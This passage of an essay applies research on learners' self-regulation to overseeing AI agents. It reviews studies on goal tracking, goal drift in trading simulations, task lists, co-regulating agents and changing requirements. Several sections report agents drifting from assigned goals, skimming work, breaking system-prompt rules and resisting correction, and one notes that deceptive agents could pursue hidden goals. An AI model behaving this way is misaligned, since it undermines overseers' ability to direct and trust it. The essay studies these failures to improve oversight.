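Checking progress requires evidence of what happened. Winne prefers traces to learners' own accounts, partly because a questionnaire that begins "When you study..." is too general, its wording influences what people think is worth reporting, and people forget or misremember what they did. Winne still finds self-reports useful as evidence of what learners believe about studying, because those beliefs affect what they pay attention to.

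An ideal set of traces would record every operation a learner performs, the information the learner worked on, the time, and whatever the operation produced. Winne writes that a "playback machine" could use such traces to reproduce a study session almost perfectly. Real records are much less complete. A learning website may record that a student downloaded a chapter, but the download doesn't show that the student read it.

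The user whose agent opened 11 of 80 files could see the problem from the trace. The trace might not have exposed a problem if the agent had opened all 80 but looked at only the first few lines of each. To rule out such skimming, the overseer would need to know which parts of each file the agent had read and what it noted about them, which are Winne's second and fourth features. The overseer can reasonably request this information in advance, for instance by asking for one line of findings per file with the location of each problem.

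Learners can also leave traces of their goals. Winne suggests having them fill in a note with spaces for the goal, its milestones and the signs of success. Software can then compare their later activity with the standards they chose themselves. The inference is still probabilistic, even with a good record.

### How OnGoal tracks goals in a conversation

*OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to a conversation with an AI system. It is a chat window that lists what the user has asked for and marks whether each reply complies. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, maintains the list separately from the model the user is talking to. It works in three stages after each exchange, and the chat window then displays the results.

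In the infer step, the model picks out goals from the user's message. These may be questions, requests, offers or suggestions. For example, "I want to write a story" is a request, and "You should make the story happy" is a suggestion.

In the **merge** step, the model compares the new goals with the existing ones. It can combine two similar goals, replace an old goal with a similar or contradictory new one, or keep both. If the list includes a happy ending and the user later asks for a sad story, the model should remove the happy ending.

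In the evaluation step, the model classifies the latest reply as confirming, contradicting or ignoring each goal on the list. It also writes an explanation and quotes phrases from the reply as evidence.

Small colored marks under the reply show whether each goal was confirmed (green), contradicted (red) or ignored (yellow). Clicking a mark opens the explanation and highlights the evidence in the text. A side panel lists the goals and their history, and the user can select a goal to see every reply that the model evaluated against it.

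This provides much of what Flower and colleagues wanted for writers, since the goals stay visible and users can recover earlier versions. Users can also lock a goal so that the model can't merge it. The model may replace an unlocked goal without asking, so the list records the model's interpretation of what users want, not necessarily a decision they made.

#### The writing study

Coscia and colleagues tested OnGoal with 20 people, mostly students in computing fields. Ten used OnGoal, and the other ten used a plain version that listed goals but did not merge or evaluate them. After a 12-minute practice task, each person had 15 minutes to use a language model to produce a five-paragraph article of tips on either a weekend trip or hosting an event.

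The article had to please two imaginary bosses with three goals each. One wanted informal language, storytelling and rich imagery, and the other wanted formal language, research evidence and plain facts. Both versions displayed these six goals from the start, and nobody could change them. After every reply, participants rated whether that reply met one randomly chosen goal and whether the replies as a whole had met that goal consistently. After the task, they could revise their ratings.

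| Measure | Plain version | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, seconds | 66.5 | 56.8 |
| Judging the latest reply, seconds | 29.8 | 34.1 |
| Reviewing all the replies, seconds | 19.7 | 24.4 |
| Reviewing again after the task, seconds | 16.8 | 30.0 |
| Mental demand, self-rated | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Goals confirmed, by the system's count | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Participants' rating of whether the reply met the goal, 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

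OnGoal users found the work less demanding than people with the plain version did. In Kewenig and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the planning panel increased workload. OnGoal users also tried more ways of getting the model to do what they wanted. They tended to focus on a particular goal or passage, while people with the plain version often put everything into one long prompt and repeated it when it failed.

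According to the paper's abstract, OnGoal users also spent less time reaching their goals, but the figures hardly support this. During the task, the average times for reading, judging and reviewing add up to 116 seconds with the plain version and 115 with OnGoal. People seem to have spent less time reading and more time checking, which may well be an improvement.

OnGoal users didn't meet more goals either. By the system's count, both groups' articles satisfied just under four of the six. Meeting all six may have been impossible, because some of the goals conflicted. Yet OnGoal users rated the replies higher. They may have noticed good passages that the others missed, or the green marks may have made them easier to please. It's unclear which explanation is right, because no independent judge assessed which goals the articles met.

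These results are tentative because each group had only ten people. Coscia and colleagues treat a difference as strong when the ranges of uncertainty around two averages don't overlap. The ranges for mental demand are clearly separate. The ranges for the ratings of replies and for reviewing after the task overlap slightly, although the paper describes both differences as strong. A small overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but adding another ten people could easily change the results.

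#### When the checker is wrong

OnGoal's users had doubts about its verdicts. They rated the accuracy of the evaluate stage at only 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the infer stage and 4.0 for the merge stage. One participant noticed that the system had treated similar evidence as satisfying a goal in one place and ignoring it in another. Another said, "I was fighting the LLM for what I wanted," and disliked having a right and wrong answer imposed on a matter of taste.

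Even so, participants tended to agree with the verdicts they saw. They were more confident when they agreed (4.7 out of 5) than when they disagreed (3.5). One changed a rating from no to yes after reading the system's explanation, which may have corrected a mistake or led the participant to abandon a sound judgment.

A flawed checker can still be useful. Suppose an agent translates 100 help pages for readers in Mexico, and ten of them contain vocabulary from Spain. A checking model flags eight of those ten and nine of the 90 good pages. An overseer who carefully reads only the 17 flagged pages will find eight of the ten bad ones. An overseer who reads all 100 pages without the checker and catches 60% of the bad ones will find six, after nearly six times as much reading. But an overseer who accepts every flag without reading the pages will send back nine good pages and publish two bad ones.

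These figures are invented, and they hold only if the checker knows the pages are for Mexico. If the overseer never said so, a system like OnGoal would check each page only against the request for Spanish and mark all 100 green. Tracking goals helps people notice when a reply departs from what they asked for. It helps much less with noticing what they forgot to ask for, and a screen full of green marks might make them less likely to think of it.

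### From a conversation to an agent's work

OnGoal's users spent 15 minutes exchanging a few messages with the model, and the researchers required them to judge a goal after every reply. Someone supervising an agent may look at the screen only twice a day, with nobody prompting them to judge its progress. The study therefore shows how people used a progress display when they were already paying attention, but not whether the display would get them to check on an agent.

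Whether an overseer's attention would last is hard to predict from research on people's own goals. Harkin and colleagues found that longer programs worked about as well as shorter ones, but Dignath and colleagues found larger effects in shorter studies of learners, possibly because students tire of filling in journals. Dieters and patients also have a personal reason to keep going, which an overseer watching six agents may lack.

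One way to bring an overseer back is to have the agent stop before certain actions and wait for approval. Suppose it makes 200 requests in a week and two of them are mistakes. An overseer who approves everything without reading will be right 99% of the time, and may feel that the arrangement is working well. The overall rate of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of supervision. A better measure is the share of bad requests the overseer refuses, along with the number of good ones they refuse.

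Bad requests may be too rare to show reliably how often overseers catch them. An organization could add a few harmless test requests that its overseers ought to refuse, and compare how many they catch in the first week and in the tenth. It could also limit requests to actions that are hard to undo, so that there are fewer requests and each is more likely to deserve a careful look.

The order of information may matter too. OnGoal's users tended to favor the verdict on the screen, so an approval form could show the goal and the trace first, ask the overseer whether they match, and only then reveal the checking model's opinion. When the overseer and the model disagree, the overseer can recheck a specific page or file.

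## Keeping an agent on its goal over a long task

An overseer who checks on an agent twice a day depends on it to keep working toward its goal between checks. Developers try to help by giving the agent its own scaffolds, such as a task list to update, reminders of the goal, or a second AI system that reviews the work. These are much like the planning sheets, prompts and tutors that help students.

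Much of the research on whether agents stay on course concerns goal drift, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal without anyone having decided to change it. Drift is hard to measure in ordinary work because agents have to change their subgoals as they learn more. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed criterion for telling such changes from drift. For example, an agent that starts correcting confusing English in the help pages it is translating might be doing the job well, or it might be drifting. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which two goals require opposite actions.

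### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) describe *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* as the first comprehensive evaluation of drift over long tasks. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its standing instructions, given in the system prompt, are either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step of the simulation is a financial quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal.

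Messages then push the agent toward the other goal. An agent instructed to cut emissions reads about more profitable competitors and gets emails from unhappy stakeholders, but nobody directly tells it to change its goal. Once it starts to drift, it also reads articles praising the fund's strategy.

The drift score compares how the agent invests under pressure with how the same agent invests without it. If the agent normally puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks but only 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean complete drift.

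Arike and colleagues tested four models, all long out of date, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned to minimize emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximize profits. Drift fell in every case when a stronger prompt told the agent that profit (or low emissions) was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other.

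The stronger prompt added emphasis, but it also specified how much weight the other goal should get. A human fund manager told to maximize profits might reasonably pay some attention to a stream of emails from the fund's own stakeholders. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have reflected one possible reading of an under-specified objective, and the overseer could have prevented it by writing a more specific instruction.

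That explanation works less well for a second experiment, which always used the stronger prompt. The agent first had to make money as a means to an end, then go back to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse the agents were at going back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, when the record of its work exceeded 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

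Agents were more likely to leave something undone than to do the wrong thing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the high-emission ones it already owned, despite instructions to sell them. An overseer who reviews only an agent's actions could easily miss such omissions.

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the first stage with filler of the same length. Drift mostly fell to low levels, so the distance between the instruction and the later decisions explains little of it. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. The more of these random replies the history contained, the more the agents drifted. The researchers infer that agents tend to continue the pattern of behavior in their own history, even when the instruction calls for something else. They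 consider this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that has just read dozens of its own meaningless replies may also fail for other reasons.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted during 30 quarters of direct pressure.

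The researchers then had each model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude, which work through a problem before answering, usually recognized the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered well. In a harder test, the models took over after 32 quarters spent on a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

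Many of the models that struggled in the harder test invested new money correctly but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Unclear instructions made such problems worse for some models. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt specified that its budget included stocks the fund already held.

Inherited drift matters because a company might start a job with a cheap model and pass it to a better one when the work gets difficult. If agents copy what they find in the history, it may be safer to pass on the goal and the current state of the work than the whole transcript. The experiment didn't test that remedy, and the risk seems to vary with the task. In another task, Menon and colleagues had agents decide the order in which an emergency room would see patients, and most models recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

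An agent may be hardest to keep on its goal when the reason for abandoning it sounds good. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that programming agents broke rules in their system prompts more often over time when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value, such as security. Arike and colleagues had similarly found that an email explaining how the agent could help pension funds by changing course was more effective than a blunt demand to do so.

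### Long runs with current models

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for much newer models on a task closer to real work. Agents built browser games from only a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words and some reference images. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand calls to the model, and the software had to compress the agent's history several times to fit the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

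A reviewing model sampled operations from each quarter of a run and judged whether each one still served the task, including any approved changes, and whether it followed the agent's original plan. Over full runs, 100% of the sampled operations by GPT-6 Astra served the task, as did 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's lapses broke instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. Without those lapses, its figure was 99.3%. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 lapsed most in the first quarter of the run, so gradual forgetting does not seem to be the cause.

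In the last quarter of the largest tasks, all of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations served the task, but only 91.4% followed its plan. Most of the work outside the plan came from additions approved after the agent had made it. An overseer who judged the agent against its first plan would have mistaken this work for drift.

These results come from favorable conditions, in which the agent had a long specification and a separate planning stage, and nobody pushed it toward another goal. Averages can also obscure rare but severe failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business in which capable models made money in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with the context window filling up.

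Even so, forgetting the goal does not seem to be the main weakness of the agents that Bai and colleagues tested. The best one scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games did what the specification required. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 scored almost the same on those tests, yet people who played the games strongly preferred Astra's. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while Astra spent nearly 90% on full builds and browser tests. Kimi K3 was working toward the right goal but often checking its work against a poor standard.

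### A task list that the agent rewrites

Programming agents commonly keep a task list. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes OpenCode's tool for this, called "todowrite". The list works roughly like a student's planning sheet, and the agent can revise it as it works.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a list by removing it and changing nothing else. With the list, the software prompted the agent to write a plan before acting, then showed it the latest version of the plan at every turn. The table gives the results on 500 real software problems.

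| Model | Solved without list | Solved with list | Cost per task without list | Cost per task with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

Only the weakest model's success rate changed by more than chance could easily explain. The list reduced the share of its runs that ended before it edited any files from 68.6% to 27.8%. The two strongest models solved about as many problems either way, but the list made them roughly 30% cheaper to run, largely because they did less checking after changing the code. That checking was probably redundant on these problems, though an overseer with a less standard task might want to keep it.

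The scaffold helped most where the agent could not manage unaided, as one would expect of a scaffold in the educational sense. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) reports something similar for agents that control robots. A lasting written plan produced the most consistent gains across models, and adding a rule that tied each action to the plan helped open-source models most on long tasks.

One reason to show the list at every turn is that an earlier plan may quickly lose its influence on the model. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared a model's internal state with and without an earlier planning exchange, keeping all the actions the same. In Llama-3.1-70B, an old model, the difference was about four times smaller at the second action after the plan than at the first. The plan may have lost its influence that quickly, or the model may have needed it less because actions taken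 under a plan also reveal a good deal about it. Mehta and Datta recommend preserving the broader state of the task along with the plan.

These experiments measured success on tasks with a fixed test at the end, not whether the list kept agents on the goal their overseer had in mind. An agent that has misunderstood that goal can still divide the wrong task into sensible steps.

### Restating the goal

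Repeating the goal during the work is even simpler. *Drift No More?* (2025) tested reminders at the fourth and seventh turns of conversations and found that they reduced drift. Drift also leveled off without reminders, so a long conversation need not keep getting worse.

The evidence is less clear on what a reminder should contain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) studied models playing a character and compared repeating the full character description with telling the model to think back to it. Repeating the description worked modestly better overall, but the advantage was not statistically reliable when the researchers analyzed more and less intense characters separately. Playing a character also differs from completing a task. Still, stating the actual goal, such as that the pages are for readers in Mexico, takes only a few more words than "remember the goal", so an overseer has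 little reason to use the vaguer reminder.

Reminders matter more when the software summarizes an agent's history to save space. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), the summary can silently leave out rules the operator set. Rules specific to one workplace are more likely to be lost than general prohibitions. A stronger model helps only if its summaries keep the rules. The proposed remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately so that the software never summarizes them. It adds little overhead and addresses failures like the inbox agent's loss of its user's original instruction.

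Pinning works only for rules that someone has stated and the software can quote, so it cannot protect unwritten expectations. A message from someone impersonating the operator can also defeat it.

Fan and colleagues always kept the original task description word for word, even when their software summarized everything else, so their agents never had to rely on the task list for the user's request. The list might be more useful in a system that drops the original request, although it would be better to fix the system so that it keeps the request.

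### A second agent as co-regulator

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for having a separate agent supervise the work as it happens, because an agent may not carry out its plan and a check at the end may find a problem only after the agent has wasted a day. According to the paper, drift is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look plausible. The paper trains the supervising agent to detect and correct it.

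In *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) borrowed more directly from education. Research on engineering students has used self-regulation and co-regulation to support their learning. They wanted to know whether the same ideas would help agents avoid design fixation, the tendency to settle too early on one kind of solution.

The task was to design a 400-volt battery pack from standard cylindrical cells, with as much capacity as possible. The pack had to hold at least 50 amp-hours (Ah), supply 48 amps without getting hotter than 60°C, and fit in a box one meter square and 25 centimeters high. The agent chose the position, spacing and connections of the cells. One program then calculated the design's performance, and another checked that it was valid and within the limits.

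A designer can cool the pack by spacing the cells out or by adding more of them. Adding cells spreads the current, and the heat from each cell depends on the square of the current through it. In a 50 Ah pack, 20 parallel strings share the 48 amps, so each cell carries 2.4 amps. With 40 strings, each cell carries 1.2 amps and gives off a quarter of the heat. The pack then gives off half as much heat and holds twice as much charge. Spacing the cells out uses up room that could hold more of them.

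Xu and colleagues compared three systems:

- **Plain retry loop.** The agent submits a design, gets the results and tries again, with its full history available. Programmers call this a Ralph Wiggum loop, after the character in *The Simpsons*.
- **Self-regulation loop.** The agent also gets a summary of its progress and instructions to set goals, plan, monitor itself and consider alternatives. After each attempt, it judges whether it is improving, stalling or getting worse, identifies what is holding the design back and chooses a strategy.
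- **Co-regulation loop.** A second agent reads the progress summary, makes those judgments and suggests a strategy to the first.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was used for every role. In all three systems, the design agent could try at most 30 designs, and could stop earlier if it had a valid design and was confident it could not meaningfully improve that design. Each system attempted the problem 30 times, with no memory of earlier runs.

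| | Plain retry loop | Self-regulation loop | Co-regulation loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid final design | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mean capacity, Ah | 72.07 | 106.08 | 141.17 |
| Median capacity, Ah | 62.50 | 100.00 | 160.00 |
| Range, Ah | 50–135 | 50–192.5 | 50–187.5 |
| Mean number of design steps | 9.07 | 9.10 | 9.37 |

(One sentence in the paper's discussion swaps the first two means, but its statistical tests match the figures here.)

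On capacity, the self-regulation loop beat the plain loop by 0.96 standard deviations, and the co-regulation loop beat the self-regulation loop by a further 0.75. The three systems tried about the same number of designs, so the better ones gained more capacity per attempt. They were more likely to discover that adding cells helped. Twenty of the 30 co-regulated designs had more than 6,048 cells, compared with none of the plain loop's.

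The second agent was the same model as the first, so it had no extra knowledge of engineering. Xu and colleagues suggest that its advice worked as a reminder near the end of the context, where models tend to use information well. They did not test this explanation.

#### What the extra agent costs

Xu and colleagues measured resource use in design steps because simulations are often the most resource-intensive part of engineering. But the second agent adds model calls. If each design and each review takes one call, an average co-regulated run needs about 18 calls, compared with 9 for the other loops.

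Someone with 18 model calls could instead run the self-regulation loop twice and keep the better design. If capacities followed a bell curve with the published mean and spread, the better of two designs would average about 132 Ah, not far below the 141 Ah from co-regulation. The extra calls could therefore account for much of the second agent's advantage over self-regulation, but not its advantage over plain retrying, since the best of the plain loop's 29 valid designs reached only 135 Ah. Running any loop twice would also double the number of simulations, so the better choice depends on whether simulations or model calls cost more.

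The cause of the first improvement is uncertain as well. The self-regulation loop added a progress summary and several instructions at once, including one to pursue higher-performing designs. The plain agent had the goal of maximizing capacity but was not pushed toward it in the same way. Some of the gain may have come from asking for more, much as difficult goals improve people's performance.

The experiment used one model and one problem, so it also can't show how widely the result applies. The goal never changed, and a program could calculate exactly how close each design came to it. A co-regulating agent that reviews a persuasive report has no such number and could easily praise a weak draft or send a good one in the wrong direction. The experiment does show that a second agent can help the first pursue a measurable goal. It didn't test whether the second agent would notice a wrong goal,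 because that agent never had to ask whether the client really wanted the largest possible capacity.

### Proposals for metacognition in AI systems

The loops in the battery experiment are routines that people designed. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that fixed routines will not be enough for agents that keep learning new abilities. Such an agent would need to know what it can do and which ways of learning suit a task, plan what to learn and how, and evaluate whether the plan is working. The paper calls this metacognition extrinsic when people or a fixed program control it, and intrinsic when the agent makes the decisions.

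They give two reasons for preferring more of the intrinsic kind. First, a routine that suits one subject may be useless in another. For example, an agent can learn mathematics by training on its own reasoning that led to correct answers, but this requires problems with known answers. Second, a routine can stop suiting an agent as the agent improves, such as when its ability to produce solutions outgrows its ability to check them.

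Liu and van der Schaar's most persuasive example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and decides for itself which skill to learn next. It outperformed versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts. But Voyager's method of learning stayed fixed, and they describe their observations as preliminary. The battery experiment doesn't test their claim, because its agents had no memory between runs and couldn't carry anything from one design to the next.

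Liu and van der Schaar don't want agents to control their own learning completely, because they might get stuck in an unproductive loop or develop in ways that conflict with human values. They suggest dividing the work. For instance, people could set the broad objectives and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. People could hand over more control as the agent became more capable and trustworthy.

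*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) makes a broader proposal for any AI system that has to regulate its own output. It defines metacognition by four functions, without claiming that the system is aware of anything. Suppose the translating agent estimates that it is 80% sure about Mexico. Making the estimate is monitoring, deciding that 80% is too low is evaluation, asking the overseer is control, and remembering the answer for the next batch of pages is adaptation.

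Ji and colleagues add that these functions must also work where people use the system. Someone has to understand the warning, be able to act on it and be responsible for what happens next. In their example, a system tells a rejected loan applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision. This may be true but useless to someone who cannot earn more, so the system should consider whether to qualify or withhold the advice.

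One objection is that so much reflection would make systems slow and expensive. Ji and colleagues reply that good self-regulation includes knowing when to stop, which fits the finding that a task list made strong programming agents cheaper to run. They also acknowledge that poor criticism can steer a system away from its goal. Their article presents an argument but no experiments, so it is more useful for finding gaps in a system's design than for predicting how much a particular scaffold will help.

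### Better pursuit of the wrong goal

An aid that keeps an agent on its goal does so whether or not the goal is good. In the emergency room simulation, the agent was assigned the goal of putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and was pressured to treat the most seriously ill first. An agent with a perfect score for resisting drift left sicker people waiting because they had no insurance.

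This matters even when the goal isn't cruel. Suppose the buyer of the battery pack pays for every cell but forgot to say so in the brief. A pack with the minimum capacity needs about 2,160 cells, while the most common co-regulated design used 8,100. The plain retry loop, which did worst in the experiment, would have suited this buyer best. A second agent that took the brief at face value and did its job well would have made the result worse for this buyer.

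The objection is more serious for agents with goals of their own. Arike and colleagues note that a deceptive agent becomes more dangerous if it can pursue its hidden goal coherently over a long period. Menon and colleagues add that agents that resist drift may also be less corrigible (willing to accept correction).

Drift is a poor safeguard. An agent that forgets its goal may also forget the rule that it must ask before deleting anything, and nobody can control which one it forgets. An agent can also resist drift and still accept correction. GPT-5.1 resisted drift best in Menon and colleagues' experiments, and it switched at once when the researchers rewrote the goal in its system prompt. Qwen3-235B, which drifted easily, consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

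An overseer could reduce the risk of an agent diligently pursuing a misunderstood goal by having the reviewing agent read the original request. Suppose a translating agent's task list says that the pages are for Spain, though the request never mentioned Spain. A reviewer that reads only the task list will check that every page uses vocabulary from Spain and help the agent make the same mistake more consistently, whereas one that reads the request might notice the mistake.

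## Changing the goal while the work is under way

Goal revision is a deliberate change to a goal by someone entitled to make it. People often revise goals badly even in their own work, and delegation adds the problem of communicating the change. A reviewing agent that compares the work with the original request will object to every change the overseer has approved since. If the battery buyer remembers on the second day that each cell costs money, the agent should stop adding cells, and the reviewer should stop recommending them.

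### How people respond to falling short

Someone who falls short of a goal can put in more effort, try other tactics, lower the standard or give the goal up. Winne and Hadwin's model describes these options but offers little help in choosing among them.

The size of the gap seems to have a large influence on how people revise their goals. *Revising Career Goals on LinkedIn* (Vogt, Rohmann and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 37 studies, mostly of university students, which found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The size of the gap and the size of the revision had a correlation of 0.51.

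This describes what people do, which isn't always sensible. Suppose Tracy gets only four of her ten equations right after a sleepless night. The gap is large, so she might well cut her target from eight to five, although she has learned almost nothing about whether eight was reasonable. An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent that answers 300 of 1,000 customer emails. If the agent stopped at lunchtime because a password expired, the overseer should renew the password and keep the target.

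*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) covers 235 studies of how people adjust goals that run into difficulty. It distinguishes goal disengagement (letting a goal go) from reengagement (taking up another). Letting a goal go can make sense when it has become unattainable or when pursuing it takes too many resources.

Riddell and colleagues describe three ways to reengage. Suppose a student plans to interview ten nurses about night shifts but gets only three replies. The student could pursue the same larger goal another way, such as by using published interviews. They could also choose a different topic, or interview the three nurses and claim less in the essay. Only changing the topic abandons the project's purpose, so it helps to know that purpose before deciding what to drop.

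The evidence that letting go of a goal helps is weaker than the advice suggests. An earlier meta-analysis that Riddell and colleagues cite found that wellbeing correlated only 0.08 with goal disengagement and 0.19 with goal reengagement. They rate the evidence in their own review as low to moderate, partly because many studies measured everything at a single point in time. The correlations may arise because people who already feel well find it easier to move on.

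People do seem to give up a goal more easily when they have another to pursue. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on disengagement, describes an experiment in which people high in optimism and self-mastery gave up faster on unsolvable anagrams if they had another task available. According to the review, people also find it easier to drop subgoals than higher-level goals, provided the subgoal isn't strongly tied to the main one.

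An overseer may be reluctant to abandon three days of paid work, so an agent that reports a dead end could also report what it could most usefully do instead. Riddell and colleagues note that theorists expect trouble when people stop caring about a goal but keep working on it. Delegated work carries a similar risk, because an overseer can give up on a plan on Tuesday, forget to tell the agent, and leave it working on the plan until Friday.

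### Groups that have to agree on a change

Students working together have a similar difficulty, since a change that one member makes privately doesn't help the rest. Allyson Hadwin, Sanna Järvelä and Mariel Miller developed a model of how groups regulate their learning, one of two newer models that Panadero added to the older ones in his review. Järvelä (2024) describes shared regulation as a group's "negotiated, iterative fine-tuning" of how its members think, act and feel about the work.

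The negotiation has to cover what the task is. Suppose four students must write a report on flooding in their town. Two want to explain its causes, and two want to recommend defenses. Even if each student plans carefully and checks their own pages, the four parts won't make a coherent report. If the group later decides to concentrate on one street, all four need to know whether that changes the question the report answers or only the example it uses.

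Researchers and teachers use two kinds of aid to reveal such disagreements. A collaboration script tells members what to do and in what order. It might have each student write one sentence about what the assignment requires, then have the group compare the sentences and write a common version. Students write alone first because otherwise the group may adopt whatever the most confident member says. An awareness tool displays the members' answers side by side, perhaps with ratings of how clear they find the goal, so students can see where they disagree, though they still have to settle the disagreement themselves.

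An overseer and an agent could follow the same script. Suppose the agent has been told to move a customer database, and each writes down the goal without seeing the other's version. The overseer writes "Staff can look up any customer on Monday," and the agent writes "Copy every customer record without alteration." Both are fair readings of the instruction, but they will require different actions once the records turn out to contain mistakes. The order matters here too, because an agent that reads the overseer's sentence first may just paraphrase it. The two could repeat the exercise after any large change.

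Education researchers have proposed bringing AI into shared regulation, though mostly in a different role. In *Human and artificial intelligence collaboration for socially shared regulation in learning*, Järvelä, Nguyen and Hadwin (2023) argue for combining human and AI strengths and offer their frameworks as an opportunity to gather evidence. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Edwards, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) design artificial agents to help learners regulate their work together. In *Human-AI Shared Regulation for Hybrid Intelligence in Learning and Teaching*, Nguyen (2025) sets out concepts and propositions for future research.

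In these proposals the AI system helps people who are learning, whereas an overseer's agent does the work itself. The overseer also keeps the final say, while students in a group usually have about equal standing. The proposals offer ideas to try with agents, but no evidence that those ideas work.

### Experiments with changing requirements

Experiments on AI systems show more directly what happens when a user changes course. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations from problems with known answers. The simulated user might reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York generally), or switch from a related task to the original problem. By the last message, the request always matched the original problem, so the same answer key applied.

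The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved when each kind of change occurred twice.

| Changes during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| None, full request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revealed | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71.0 |

Switching tasks hurt performance more than any other single change. The gap between 65% and 71% in the last two rows may well be due to chance, since there were only 100 database problems.

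Part of the problem was that models lost track of the request. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but only 82% after two switches. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored with a single clear request. The old material therefore seems to interfere even when the model is given the right goal.

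Some drops in these experiments have causes other than changing goals. On software problems, GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but it easily reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. GPT 5.5 fell only from 86% to 80%, a difference of three problems out of 50.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made the conversations harder by having users replace some requirements and withdraw others. Eight models earned full marks on 58% to 64% of tasks when they received the final request directly, but on only 18% to 26% in the conversations where the requirements changed most. The changes lowered scores more than the length of the conversation did. On the same tasks, average scores were 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.469 for an equally long one with changes.

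StateForge addresses intent drift, in which requirements the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the result. It uses a model to keep a list of the requirements currently in force. Each user message can add, delete or replace a requirement. StateForge also removes conclusions that depended on a deleted requirement. An ordinary summary might keep these conclusions because they still look sensible.

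They tested it with one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 125 tasks.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0.367 |
| Conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Conversation in compacted form | 0.392 |
| Conversation plus StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Final request alone | 0.778 |

Keeping a list helped, but the last two rows are the most useful for an overseer. A model with a perfect list and the old conversation did much worse than a model that had never seen the conversation. Passing on only the goal and the current state of the work, the remedy suggested for inherited drift, may therefore also suit a major change of goal, unless the agent still needs something from the old conversation.

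A list may not need special software either. Zhang and colleagues also compared StateForge with simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls, and could not show that StateForge was better.

#### When changing requirements helped

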